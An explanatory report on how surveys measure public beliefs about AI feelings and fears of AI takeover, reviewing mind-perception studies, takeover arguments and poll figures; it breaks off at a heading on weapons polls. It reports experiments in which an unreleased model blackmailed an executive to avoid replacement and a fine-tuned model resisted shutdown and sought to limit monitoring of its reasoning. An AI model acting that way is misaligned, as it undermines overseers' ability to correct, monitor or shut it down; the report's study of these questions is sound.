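# How public beliefs about AI minds relate to fears of AI risk

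## The two beliefs and how surveys measure them

Pollsters and psychologists who study public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) have taken a particular interest in whether people think an AI such as the chatbot ChatGPT feels anything, and whether they think an AI could escape human control and seize weapons or computer networks. These are separate questions, and a person can say yes to either one and no to the other, though science fiction often combines them in stories about a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers.

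The question about feeling is whether an AI system has experience, meaning that it can feel or perceive, so that there is something it is like to be the system, as there is for a patient with toothache but not for the dentist's drill. Surveys mainly call this sentience, consciousness or subjective experience, terms that differ slightly in meaning. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) uses "sentient" for a being capable of good or bad feelings such as happiness and suffering, which is narrower than experience in general.

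The question about seizing weapons draws on the concepts of agency, autonomy and takeover. Agency is the capacity to plan, decide and act, with or without feelings. A satnav has a little agency because it can find a way round a traffic jam. Autonomy is the part of agency that involves acting on one's own goals without being told to. A cat that goes out hunting has autonomy, but a satnav does not because someone has to enter its destination. Takeover means an AI system gaining control of weapons, networks or institutions against human wishes. On a smaller scale, a smart-home system would take over a house if it changed the locks and kept running the house after its owners had ordered it to stop.

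No survey can settle whether an AI has experience. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the ontological question (is the system conscious?) from the attributional one (do people ascribe consciousness to it, and on what basis?), and notes that the cues that sway people may not match what would make a system conscious. Caviola studies the attributional question because public belief will shape regulation, consumer demand and decisions about AI rights even if the belief is wrong. He also distinguishes belief in sentience from moral consideration, the view that an AI's treatment or interests matter. People may believe an AI is sentient without giving it moral consideration, as many do with animals.

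### How people judge minds

Psychologists call the judgement that another being has a mind "mind perception". For a long time they mostly assumed that people judged minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested this assumption with an online survey of 13 characters, including a frog, a family dog, a five-month-old baby, an adult woman, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Each questionnaire covered one capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. Respondents compared the characters in 78 pairs and marked which character in each pair had more of that capacity. About 2,040 people completed 2,399 questionnaires.

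The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters, and found that the 18 capacities formed two groups. Eleven of them, led by hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, made up a dimension they named Experience. The other seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, made up Agency. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and Agency for 8%, but a character could still score high on one and low on the other. God, for example, was rated high in agency and low in experience. People were also more willing to punish characters with more agency, and more reluctant to harm characters with more experience.

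In their supporting data, Gray and colleagues reported how closely each capacity tracked each dimension, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hunger scored 0.97 on Experience and 0.15 on Agency, so it mainly reflects Experience. Consciousness scored 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency, so it reflects both about equally. A pollster who asks whether an AI is "conscious" may therefore be collecting opinions about both how clever it is and whether it feels.

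Kismet was the only robot among the 13. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), people placed its agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman's. The paper's own study covered far more machines. In it, 975 US adults each rated a random half of 26 entities, 14 of them AIs, on scales from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency (can it make plans and work towards goals, and can it exercise self-control?) and two measured experience (can it feel physical or emotional pain, or pleasure?). The AIs' average agency ratings ran from 22, for a robot puppy named Jennie, to 39, for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Their average experience ratings ran from 5 to 17. The puppy rated highest on experience, but still far below an ant, and ChatGPT's rating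 did not differ significantly from a rock's.

More recent figures also put AI higher on agency than on experience. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs and a museum, who rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a scale from 1 to 7. The agency figure is just above the middle of the scale, whereas Ladak and colleagues' figures are well below the middle of theirs. This difference may be partly due to the questions, since Banks and Li's measure followed the 2007 list, which includes easier capacities such as remembering and communicating. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests that people rate agency higher because it fits their idea of a machine as something built to compute and carry out tasks, whereas they regard feeling as a mark of being human.

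Two may not be the right number of dimensions. Other psychologists have proposed models with one, three or five, and a factor analysis of 13 characters is limited evidence. But researchers have also found the two-dimensional structure in studies of robots, and most of the work on AI uses it.

### Turning belief in AI feelings into a question

The bluntest method is a yes/no question. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report on their AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. They first define sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering", then ask whether any existing robot or AI is sentient, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the answers. The result is easy to report, but someone who thinks AI sentience is barely possible and someone who is nearly convinced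 of it may both tick "not sure".

Ratings of capacities capture those finer distinctions. The same survey has sliders from 0 to 100 for faculties such as "having feelings" and "thinking analytically", so a respondent can deny an AI one and grant it the other. But a rating of 35 is ambiguous. It could reflect a weak belief that the AI has strong feelings, a firm belief that it has faint ones, or no real opinion.

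Some survey questions about AI's capacities also measure both beliefs at once. In 2023 Anthis and colleagues added capacities drawn from AI safety research, including "seeking power", to the list for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Someone who gives a chatbot a high score on that item is both describing its mind and expressing a worry. If a measure of perceived mind includes the item, part of any correlation between perceived mind and fear comes from this overlap.

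### Turning fear into a question

Perceived threat means how harmful people say AI is or may become, and it is much broader than fear of takeover. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) developed a scale to measure it in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*. They separated threat from fear. In the psychology they drew on, a person first judges that something could harm them, then feels fear if they also doubt that they can cope. Someone applying for a loan, for example, is probably not scared of the bank's computer, but may well see a threat in what it could decide. So the researchers wrote items about threat and measured fear separately, with the words "afraid", "frightened" and "anxious".

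Their scale has twelve items, three for each of four things an AI can do: recognise something, predict it, recommend an action, or decide on one. Respondents rate how threatening they find each, from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening"). The items have blanks for the subject matter, so other researchers can refit them. In autumn 2019 the team tried the scale on 891 members of a German online panel, each of whom answered about loans, hiring or medical treatment. These are the average ratings for one item of each kind:

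| What the AI does | Loans | Hiring | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects (e.g. a disease) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Forecasts a development | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Recommends an action | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Decides on an action | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

People found an AI that makes decisions more threatening than one that gives advice, and the difference was largest in medicine. The panel was well educated (82% had the highest German school-leaving certificate), so the ratings are a poor guide to how threatened Germans in general feel. No item involved an AI takeover or anything close to it, so a respondent could choose 5 all twelve times without having imagined one.

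Kieslich and colleagues designed their scale partly in response to an older set of items from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, which they thought mixed too many things. One of those items measured how afraid people were of "robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". Because the item itself mentions autonomy, it can't measure whether people would be afraid of robots if they weren't already thinking about autonomy.

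General harm, extinction and takeover are different outcomes, and a person who expects one may not expect the others. Anthis and colleagues ask about the first two. For general harm, people say whether they agree that robots and AIs "may be harmful to" them personally, people in the USA, and future generations. For extinction, they say whether they agree that AI is likely to cause it, and how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. AI could contribute to extinction without taking over, for example if people used it to build a weapon they couldn't control. AI could also take over while humans survive.

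Several pollsters have tried to distinguish harm by AI itself from harm by people using it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had one question on whether future AI could threaten human survival and another on which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also distinguished AI acting on its own from people using AI against others. This distinction comes closer to measuring fear of an AI takeover, though an AI agent can do harm on its own without gaining control of anything.

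"Control" means different things in these surveys. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a group of questions on loss of human control, separate from those on jobs, safety testing and responsibility for harm. Anthis and colleagues asked respondents whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. But one of the risk items in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, reads "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives". Someone annoyed at an automated hiring system could fully agree with that without fearing that humanity will lose control of AI.

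Questions about AI weapons are less useful for measuring views on an AI takeover than they may seem. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked US adults whether they would ever let an AI weapon, rather than a human, make the final decision to kill someone in wartime. This question is about allowing commanders to hand over a decision, whereas in a takeover AI would gain control without anyone handing it over. People can also object to AI weapons simply because they consider them unreliable. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a report from the US technology think tank ITIF, 75% said the technology was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

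Very few studies explicitly mention AI seizing weapons or networks. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes close with an item on major cyber attacks against civilian targets within a decade or two. The item's example is that advanced AI might "infiltrate and reprogram computer systems, like power grids or military computer systems". Respondents used separate sliders to rate how likely this was and how much it would matter, which is better than asking "how concerned are you?", a question that combines the two. But the item describes attacks "enabled by" AI, so a respondent picturing human hackers using AI as a tool could give the same answer as one picturing AI acting on its own.

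All this makes it risky to compare figures from different polls. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on how the question is framed, who is in the sample and when the poll takes place.

### Correlation, random assignment and Cohen's d

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things go together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they always rise together). Across the 13 characters in the 2007 study, Gray and colleagues found that reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its perceived experience and at only 0.26 with its perceived agency. How much a character was seen as deserving punishment correlated at 0.22 with experience and 0.82 with agency.

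Those correlations are across characters. To learn whether people who believe that AI feels also tend to fear that it will take over, researchers have to correlate answers across people, and the two kinds of correlation can differ widely. Neither kind shows what causes what. Believing that AI has a mind might make people afraid of it, fear might lead them to imagine a mind, or regular exposure to AI news might cause both the belief and the fear.

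Random assignment deals with that problem. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Everyone then rated language models on 40 mental capacities. Random assignment should have made the groups similar on average in age, education and prior opinion, so the video is the likely cause of the companion group's higher ratings. The three videos shared most of their material but differed in framing, meaning which aspects of the subject they emphasized.

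In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different short descriptions and then ask everyone the same questions. Banks and Li did something similar before their participants chatted with an AI companion called Jackie. One group read about how Jackie "computes", and the other read about how Jackie "thinks", which is anthropomorphic language (wording that gives a machine human traits). The "thinks" description also credited Jackie with deep emotion, so it raised agency and experience together, and any effect could come from either one. An experiment has to vary the two separately to tell their effects apart.

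Cohen's d measures the size of such an effect. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual answers around their average. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 56 times in 100 at d = 0.2 and about 71 times at d = 0.8.

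The German threat ratings can show how d is calculated, because Kieslich and colleagues randomly assigned people to their topics. For an AI that decides, the hiring group averaged 4.44 and the medical group 4.02. The spread was about 0.98, so d is 0.42 divided by 0.98, or roughly 0.4. For an AI that detects, the averages were 3.17 and 1.84 with a spread of about 1.06, so d is nearly 1.3. Values above 2 are rare, but *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* reports a d of 2.37 between participants' consciousness ratings for a human and for ChatGPT. The d between their ratings for ChatGPT and a second AI was 0.37.

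## Whether an AI that feels would be more likely to seize power

Researchers who think an AI could take over usually base their argument on its goals and abilities, and the argument is the same whether or not the AI has conscious experience. So under this argument, believing that a chatbot feels is not a reason to be more afraid of it.

### The standard argument for takeover

The argument has many versions. One of the best known comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose six premises Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists before criticising them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends a key premise of a similar argument. The two versions share a core that fits into four premises:

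1. Companies will build capable AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals in the world.
2. Some of these agents will have goals that their makers did not intend.
3. For most goals, it helps to stay switched on and to gain resources.
4. Some of the agents will be able to do both against human resistance.

The first premise is the least controversial. A language model on its own isn't much of an agent, as Tarsney notes, but developers can put one inside a larger program. A user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and the program carries it out and adjusts to what happens. Such systems can replace human labour, so companies have good reason to build them.

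The second premise rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. A very intelligent machine could in principle have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, so making an AI cleverer does not guarantee that it will care about people. Training can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

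The third premise is about instrumental goals, which are goals worth pursuing because they help achieve other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) illustrated them with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off. It could also use more computing power. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, adds money for chess books and tutors.

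Tarsney puts this mathematically by modelling a goal as a utility function, which gives every possible final outcome a number from 0 to 1. The agent picks the option with the highest expected number. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws the numbers at random without favouring any outcome in advance. In a very simple case, shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. Each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so an agent with a random goal has a nine in ten chance of preferring to stay on.

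In real choices, each of two options may allow outcomes that the other rules out, in which case neither gives more power overall. Tarsney concludes that the premise often predicts little about what an agent will do. It predicts more when absolute power is within reach, because an agent with absolute power could bring about whatever outcome it ranked first.

Thorstad's more basic objection is that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AIs would take over because power is useful must also show that they'd care so little about the consequences that they'd accept permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this. His criticism of the random-goals model seems fair, since developers don't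 pick goals at random. It leaves open how well training works, which is the subject of the second premise.

### Why experience is not one of the premises

A goal in Tarsney's sense is a ranking of outcomes, and a program can act on a ranking without feeling anything, though words such as "goal" and "want" can suggest feelings. Bostrom objects to calling instrumental goals "drives" because the word implies a felt urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also argues that an agent that places no value on its own survival would still often have reason to survive, as a means to its other goals.

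The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If you had studied a program and worked out that running it would destroy the human race, he argues, learning that it would also create a conscious machine should make "absolutely no difference" to your prediction. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen quotes this passage in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025).

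VanRullen reverses the thought experiment by imagining a magic wand, like the fairy's in *Pinocchio*, that could make an existing AI conscious without making it any cleverer. Any danger from the AI's abilities would have been there already. This holds even for a highly capable system, though VanRullen compared the AI of 2025 to a cockroach or a mouse, which is much too low for what AI can do now.

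Feeling and seeking power can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Seeks power | Does not seek power |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels** | A dictator, or a conscious AI that kills humanity and builds its own civilisation | A family dog, or a conscious AI that is content to answer questions |
| **Does not feel** | A chess robot that copies itself onto other computers so that nobody can stop it playing | A pocket calculator, or the chess computer Deep Blue |

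The table shows that an AI could have either property without the other. The two could still be correlated, just as height and skill at basketball are, even though not every tall person plays well. There are several reasons why experience and danger might go together in AI.

### Feelings as motives

People avoid death partly because they dread it, so an AI with feelings might have a motive to resist shutdown that an unfeeling one lacks. The chess robot weakens this argument, because it resists shutdown without dreading anything. But dread and the robot's goal could lead to different behaviour. If the robot's goal is for as much good chess as possible to be played, it has no reason to object when its owner wants to replace it with a better player. An AI that dreaded its own end would object anyway, and would be harder to switch off safely.

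The best reply is that dread of shutdown matters here only because it makes survival a final goal, and a programmer could give that goal to a system that feels nothing. An AI could also have feelings without dreading shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, think the machinery that solves problems can come without the machinery that feels. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare thinking to sneezing. Some parts of the body force the air out and others produce the feeling of a sneeze, so a body without a brain could in principle sneeze and feel nothing.

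Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides some experimental evidence about the part of emotion that affects behaviour. The researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the model's pattern of internal activity for each one. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see what changed.

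In one test the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another AI was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios like this. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. A moderate dose of "anger" led to more blackmail, but a large dose made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which threw away its leverage. (The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.)

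The study shows that a pattern which works like desperation can make an AI more dangerous, and that one which works like calm can make it safer. Anthropic says explicitly that these findings don't reveal whether the model feels anything. A safety team would want to monitor both patterns even if it were certain that the model felt nothing. If the patterns did come with experience, it would still matter a great deal which feelings the AI had.

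An AI's description of itself can affect its behaviour too. *Consciousness Cluster* trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples to say that it is conscious and has feelings. In tests of 20 preferences that the examples did not cover, the model now sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and wanted more autonomy. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring.

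These results could worry someone who fears a takeover, because shutdown and monitoring are two of the main ways to keep an AI under control. But the model did all this openly, kept helping with tasks it said it disliked, and acted on its new preferences only when the researchers prompted it to. Two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed less. The experiment varied what the model claimed about being conscious, which may have nothing to do with whether it was. Telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than the training, so the model may have been playing a role familiar from human writing.

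### Resistance to mistreatment

If an AI can suffer, people may be making it suffer, and it may have reason to fight back. VanRullen calls this the "I, Robot" scenario, after the 2004 film. People treat a conscious and otherwise harmless AI as a mindless tool, and it turns on them as a result. Caviola writes that such treatment could involve endless work, painful tasks, and changes to an AI's memories or personality without its consent. He raises these as harms to the AI, but they would also give it grievances against people.

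This link is more direct than the others, because an AI that felt nothing would have no grievance of this kind. But suffering doesn't bring the means to resist. Battery hens suffer, for example, and have never threatened anyone. An AI whose goals people keep frustrating also has a reason to resist them whether or not the frustration hurts. Yudkowsky and Soares think that sentient AIs would deserve rights and good treatment, but that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone regardless of how people had treated it.

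So mistreatment adds most to the danger when the AI is capable enough to do serious harm and would have left people alone if they had treated it decently. In that case, treating it better would reduce the danger.

### Experience as a sign of ability

Consciousness and danger might also occur together in AI because the same advances produce both. VanRullen discusses the hypothesis that some advanced abilities, perhaps including general reasoning and monitoring one's own thinking, require consciousness. He calls this "conscious supremacy", a term borrowed from Ken Mogi. If so, companies racing to build more capable AI would end up building conscious AI, possibly without meaning to, and the most dangerous systems would all be conscious.

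Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that intelligence requires consciousness. They expect there to be more than one route to intelligence, just as fireflies make light with an enzyme in their own cells while deep-sea anglerfish get it from bacteria. They cite Deep Blue, which beat the best human chess players, and AIXI, a one-line equation for an ideal planner that contains no step where anything conscious seems to happen. But AIXI needs infinite computing power, so it can't show that a planner on a real computer could do without consciousness, and Deep Blue could only play chess. The question remains open, partly because scientists still have no agreed theory of consciousness even for humans, as *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) explains.

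If the hypothesis is right, experience would still be only a sign of danger, and how informative it is would depend on what a person already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all advanced AIs have dangerous abilities, and that 60% of those feel something, compared with 20% of the rest. Out of 100 AIs, 40 would feel, and 30 of those would have dangerous abilities. Someone who learned only that a particular AI feels should therefore raise their estimate that it has dangerous abilities from 50% to 75%. Someone who had already measured its abilities thoroughly would learn nothing more about them from finding out that it feels.

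People usually see what an AI can do before they guess whether it feels. Caviola expects that an AI with a lot of agency and a lasting memory will intuitively seem more sentient. If someone concludes that an AI is conscious because it plans impressively, and then fears it more because it is conscious, they have counted its planning twice as a reason for fear.

### What people might do if they believed that AI feels

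The most influential recent argument for a link concerns what happens if society comes to believe that AI is conscious, whether or not it is. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now works on AI safety, and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino made it in "Illusions of AI consciousness", published in *Science* in 2025. Bengio had earlier written that consciousness would not necessarily matter for the risk of extinction, and that the capabilities and intentions of AI systems would matter most.

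Bengio and Elmoznino describe two routes to danger. In the first, people who think an AI is conscious give it the goal of preserving itself, as living things have. A sufficiently intelligent AI with that goal would foresee that humans might switch it off, and would look for ways to control them or get rid of them. In the second, AI systems have a legal right to survive, which might obstruct a government that needed to shut down a dangerous class of them. They compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is already difficult even though nobody thinks bombs have rights. Bengio was blunter in a *Guardian* interview, quoted in Landymore's *Drive to Survive*, where he said that giving AIs rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down".

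Caviola suggests that people who believe an AI is sentient may oppose aligning its values with human ones because they see this as brainwashing. He also suggests that a misaligned AI could pretend to have feelings to get more freedom. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, warns that training an AI to express fear or pain makes it better able to manipulate its users. *The conscious AI is coming*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Japan Times, treats the question of whether AI is really conscious as a distraction, because a convincing imitation could be enough to start a campaign for AI rights and even citizenship.

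The most detailed reply comes from a blog post, Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*. It accepts that a right to survive could get in the way of safety, but raises several objections:

- Self-preservation takes many forms, and most people manage to value their own lives without trying to control everyone else.
- The law already restricts people who have interests of their own, for example by isolating those who carry a dangerous infection, as long as the restriction is proportionate to the threat.
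- An AI can acquire a dangerous goal of self-preservation in many ways, so making AI seem less conscious would remove only a small part of the risk.
- Refusing any protection to an AI with the wrong goals could make it less willing to cooperate.

These objections work better against the first route than the second. Proportionality allows people to shut down a dangerous AI that has rights, but someone first has to show that the danger is serious enough, and a court might take months to approve a shutdown that an engineer could have carried out in a minute. The blog post concedes that proportionality may leave a smaller margin of error. But moral consideration doesn't have to include a right to survive. Many countries ban cruelty to dogs and still allow vets to put down dangerous ones.

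Both sides agree on much of what to do. Bengio and Elmoznino want developers to build AI that works and seems more like a tool than a conscious agent, and Meditations on Digital Minds supports this enthusiastically. Many of the features researchers take as evidence of consciousness depend on agency, so an AI with less agency would probably be less dangerous and less likely to be something people could wrong.

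### Empathy as a safeguard

Being able to feel could also make an AI safer. VanRullen points out that empathy, in the sense of sharing another's feelings, seems to require having feelings. A conscious AI might therefore avoid hurting people because it understood what being hurt is like, and not only because its developers gave it rules. Several researchers have proposed this, and VanRullen knows of at least two companies that aim to promote artificial consciousness partly to reduce the risk of extinction.

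Consciousness and empathy don't guarantee that an AI would be safe, since humans have both and still built nuclear weapons. Empathy is also selective. An AI might feel for other AIs but not for people, particularly if its experiences were very unlike human ones. VanRullen claims only that consciousness could help, and he also mentions the worry that a well-meaning AI might decide to end humanity for reasons it considered benevolent.

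An AI may not need to feel empathy to behave well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the moral reasons a decent person would give. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do, but it shows that a model can weigh people's welfare in its answers even though no one has settled whether it feels. In *Consciousness Cluster*, the model that learned to claim consciousness expressed more dislike of shutdown but also more empathy towards humans.

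### When the belief is a reason for more fear

If someone already knows an AI's abilities and goals, learning that it also has feelings gives them at most a weak reason to fear it more. Learning what it feels can give them a stronger reason. An AI that dreads shutdown for its own sake, or that people are making miserable, has a motive to seize power that it might otherwise lack, which is worrying if the AI is capable enough to act on it. An AI that is content or cares about people gives no such reason for fear, and might be safer than one that feels nothing.

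Someone who accepts something like conscious supremacy and knows very little about an AI's abilities could reasonably take its ability to feel as a hint that it is more capable than they had assumed. Few people are in that position, because what persuades people that an AI feels is mostly what they have seen it do.

The link through rights and shutdown is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't depend on whether any AI is conscious. But it gives people a reason to fear how others will act on the belief that AI feels, so someone who is sure that AI feels nothing can worry about it as much as anyone. A person who has just come to believe that AI feels has reason to share the worry only if they expect that enough other people will believe it too and will conclude that nobody may switch off a dangerous system.

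## What polls find about AI feelings and AI takeover

Few Americans say that any AI is conscious today, while about half say they worry that AI will take control or wipe people out. The exact percentages are much less certain because they depend heavily on the question asked. Estimates range from 7% to about two thirds for people who think AI is already conscious, and from 16% to 73% for people who express some fear for human survival.

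### Whether any AI already feels

YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. It asked how likely it was that some AI systems "will eventually develop consciousness", and 7% answered "They already have". When Anthis and colleagues asked whether any existing robot or AI is sentient, about a fifth of US adults said yes.

Part of this gap may come from the format of the questions. YouGov asked about the future and offered only one answer about the present among a list of predictions. Someone who slightly suspected that ChatGPT is conscious could easily have chosen "Probably will happen" instead.

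The highest estimates come from counting everyone who rates AI above the very bottom of the scale. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, a press release about a study by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, reports that "Most people say yes". In the study, about two thirds of participants rated ChatGPT above the lowest point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people give ratings from 1 to 100, and 33 answer 1, 47 answer between 2 and 50, and 20 answer above 50. Counting every rating above 1 gives 67 believers, while counting only ratings above 50 gives 20.

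In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience to include perceiving as well as feeling. Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI already had it, and the public's median (middle) answer was 5%. At least half of these members of the public therefore answered 5% or more. The generous way of counting would make all of them believers, including some who were 95% sure that no AI had subjective experience. The 7% and one-fifth figures are closer to what people normally mean by belief.

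### Whether AI will ever feel

In the 2026 YouGov poll, 40% said AI consciousness has already happened (7%), definitely will happen (9%) or probably will happen (24%). Another 33% said it won't happen, and 27% weren't sure. The combined share who said it has happened or will was almost the same among Democrats (41%) and Republicans (42%).

A year earlier, YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) asked 3,516 adults the same question, and the total was higher, at 55%, taking the answers in the same order. AI became far more capable between the two polls, so public belief in AI consciousness evidently doesn't just rise with what AI can do. But the 2026 question followed a long list of possible harms from AI, which may have affected the answers.

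Caviola reports a more sceptical result in Down To Earth. He and Ali Ladak asked 1,202 US participants whether future AI could ever become conscious. 45% considered it impossible, 23% thought it possible, and the rest were unsure. These results are hard to reconcile with YouGov's. Anyone who thinks conscious AI is impossible should also say it won't happen, yet only 33% of YouGov's respondents said so. More people should also think conscious AI is possible than expect it to happen, but the 23% is well below YouGov's 40%. The two samples may have differed, or asking how likely something is may make it sound more plausible than asking whether it could ever happen.

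Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. These are the median answers:

| Chance that an AI with subjective experience exists | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

Other respondents in the same survey saw a probability and had to name the year by which AI experience would be that likely. The public's median year was 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Those answers suggest at least 90% confidence in AI experience by 2100, but people who had to name a probability for that year were only 60% sure. The respondents who named years could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made their forecasts earlier. When asked separately how likely AI was never to have experiences, the public gave a median of 25% and AI researchers gave 10%.

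People become more doubtful about AI consciousness when they judge a particular machine, even a very impressive one. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five preregistered experiments with 3,455 participants in total. The participants imagined future AI systems that behaved, looked and functioned exactly like humans. On average, they rated these systems about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee.

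People gave higher ratings if experts said the system was conscious, if they had formed an emotional connection with it, if it had a body, or if it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The largest increase came from a story in which a human gradually turned into the AI and kept their memories.

An average rating close to an ant's is consistent with a 60% chance of AI experience by 2100, since someone who thinks an AI feels as much as an ant thinks it feels something. The average also hides a split between the many participants who gave the advanced systems very low ratings and others who gave them very high ones. Caviola predicts in *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* that disagreement will last, partly because nobody can measure consciousness directly.

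### Whether AI will take control

Fox News asked the question closest to takeover in a poll of 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March 2026. It found that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, while 47% were not very or not at all concerned. The poll did not offer "somewhat concerned", which 27% chose when YouGov asked about AI ending the human race. Mildly worried voters had to choose between "very" and "not very" concerned, so the 52% probably includes many of them.

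Two polls in September 2026 separated what AI might do by itself from what people might do with it. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people will use the models to harm others. A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September made people choose between the two concerns. In that poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The 33% leaves out people who fear autonomous AI but worry more about human misuse. The CBS poll suggests that over half of Americans fear autonomous AI when they are free to worry about both.

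The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults, held between 9 and 13 October 2026. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, so more than half of those who saw a high risk of hacking did not see a high risk of extinction. Some of them may have been picturing human hackers who use AI as a tool. The poll also found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This describes dependence on AI, as when a driver with a satnav forgets how to read a map, rather than loss of control over it.

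The wording may also affect which party looks more worried. Republicans were more concerned than average in the Fox poll, at 58%. In the October poll, though, only 24% of them saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Perhaps "take control" bothers Republicans more than "extinction" does, although opinion may also have shifted in the seven months between the polls.

Support for human control is higher than any of these measures of fear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can want a precaution without expecting the disaster. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which robots try to exterminate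 humanity, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

### Polls that name weapons

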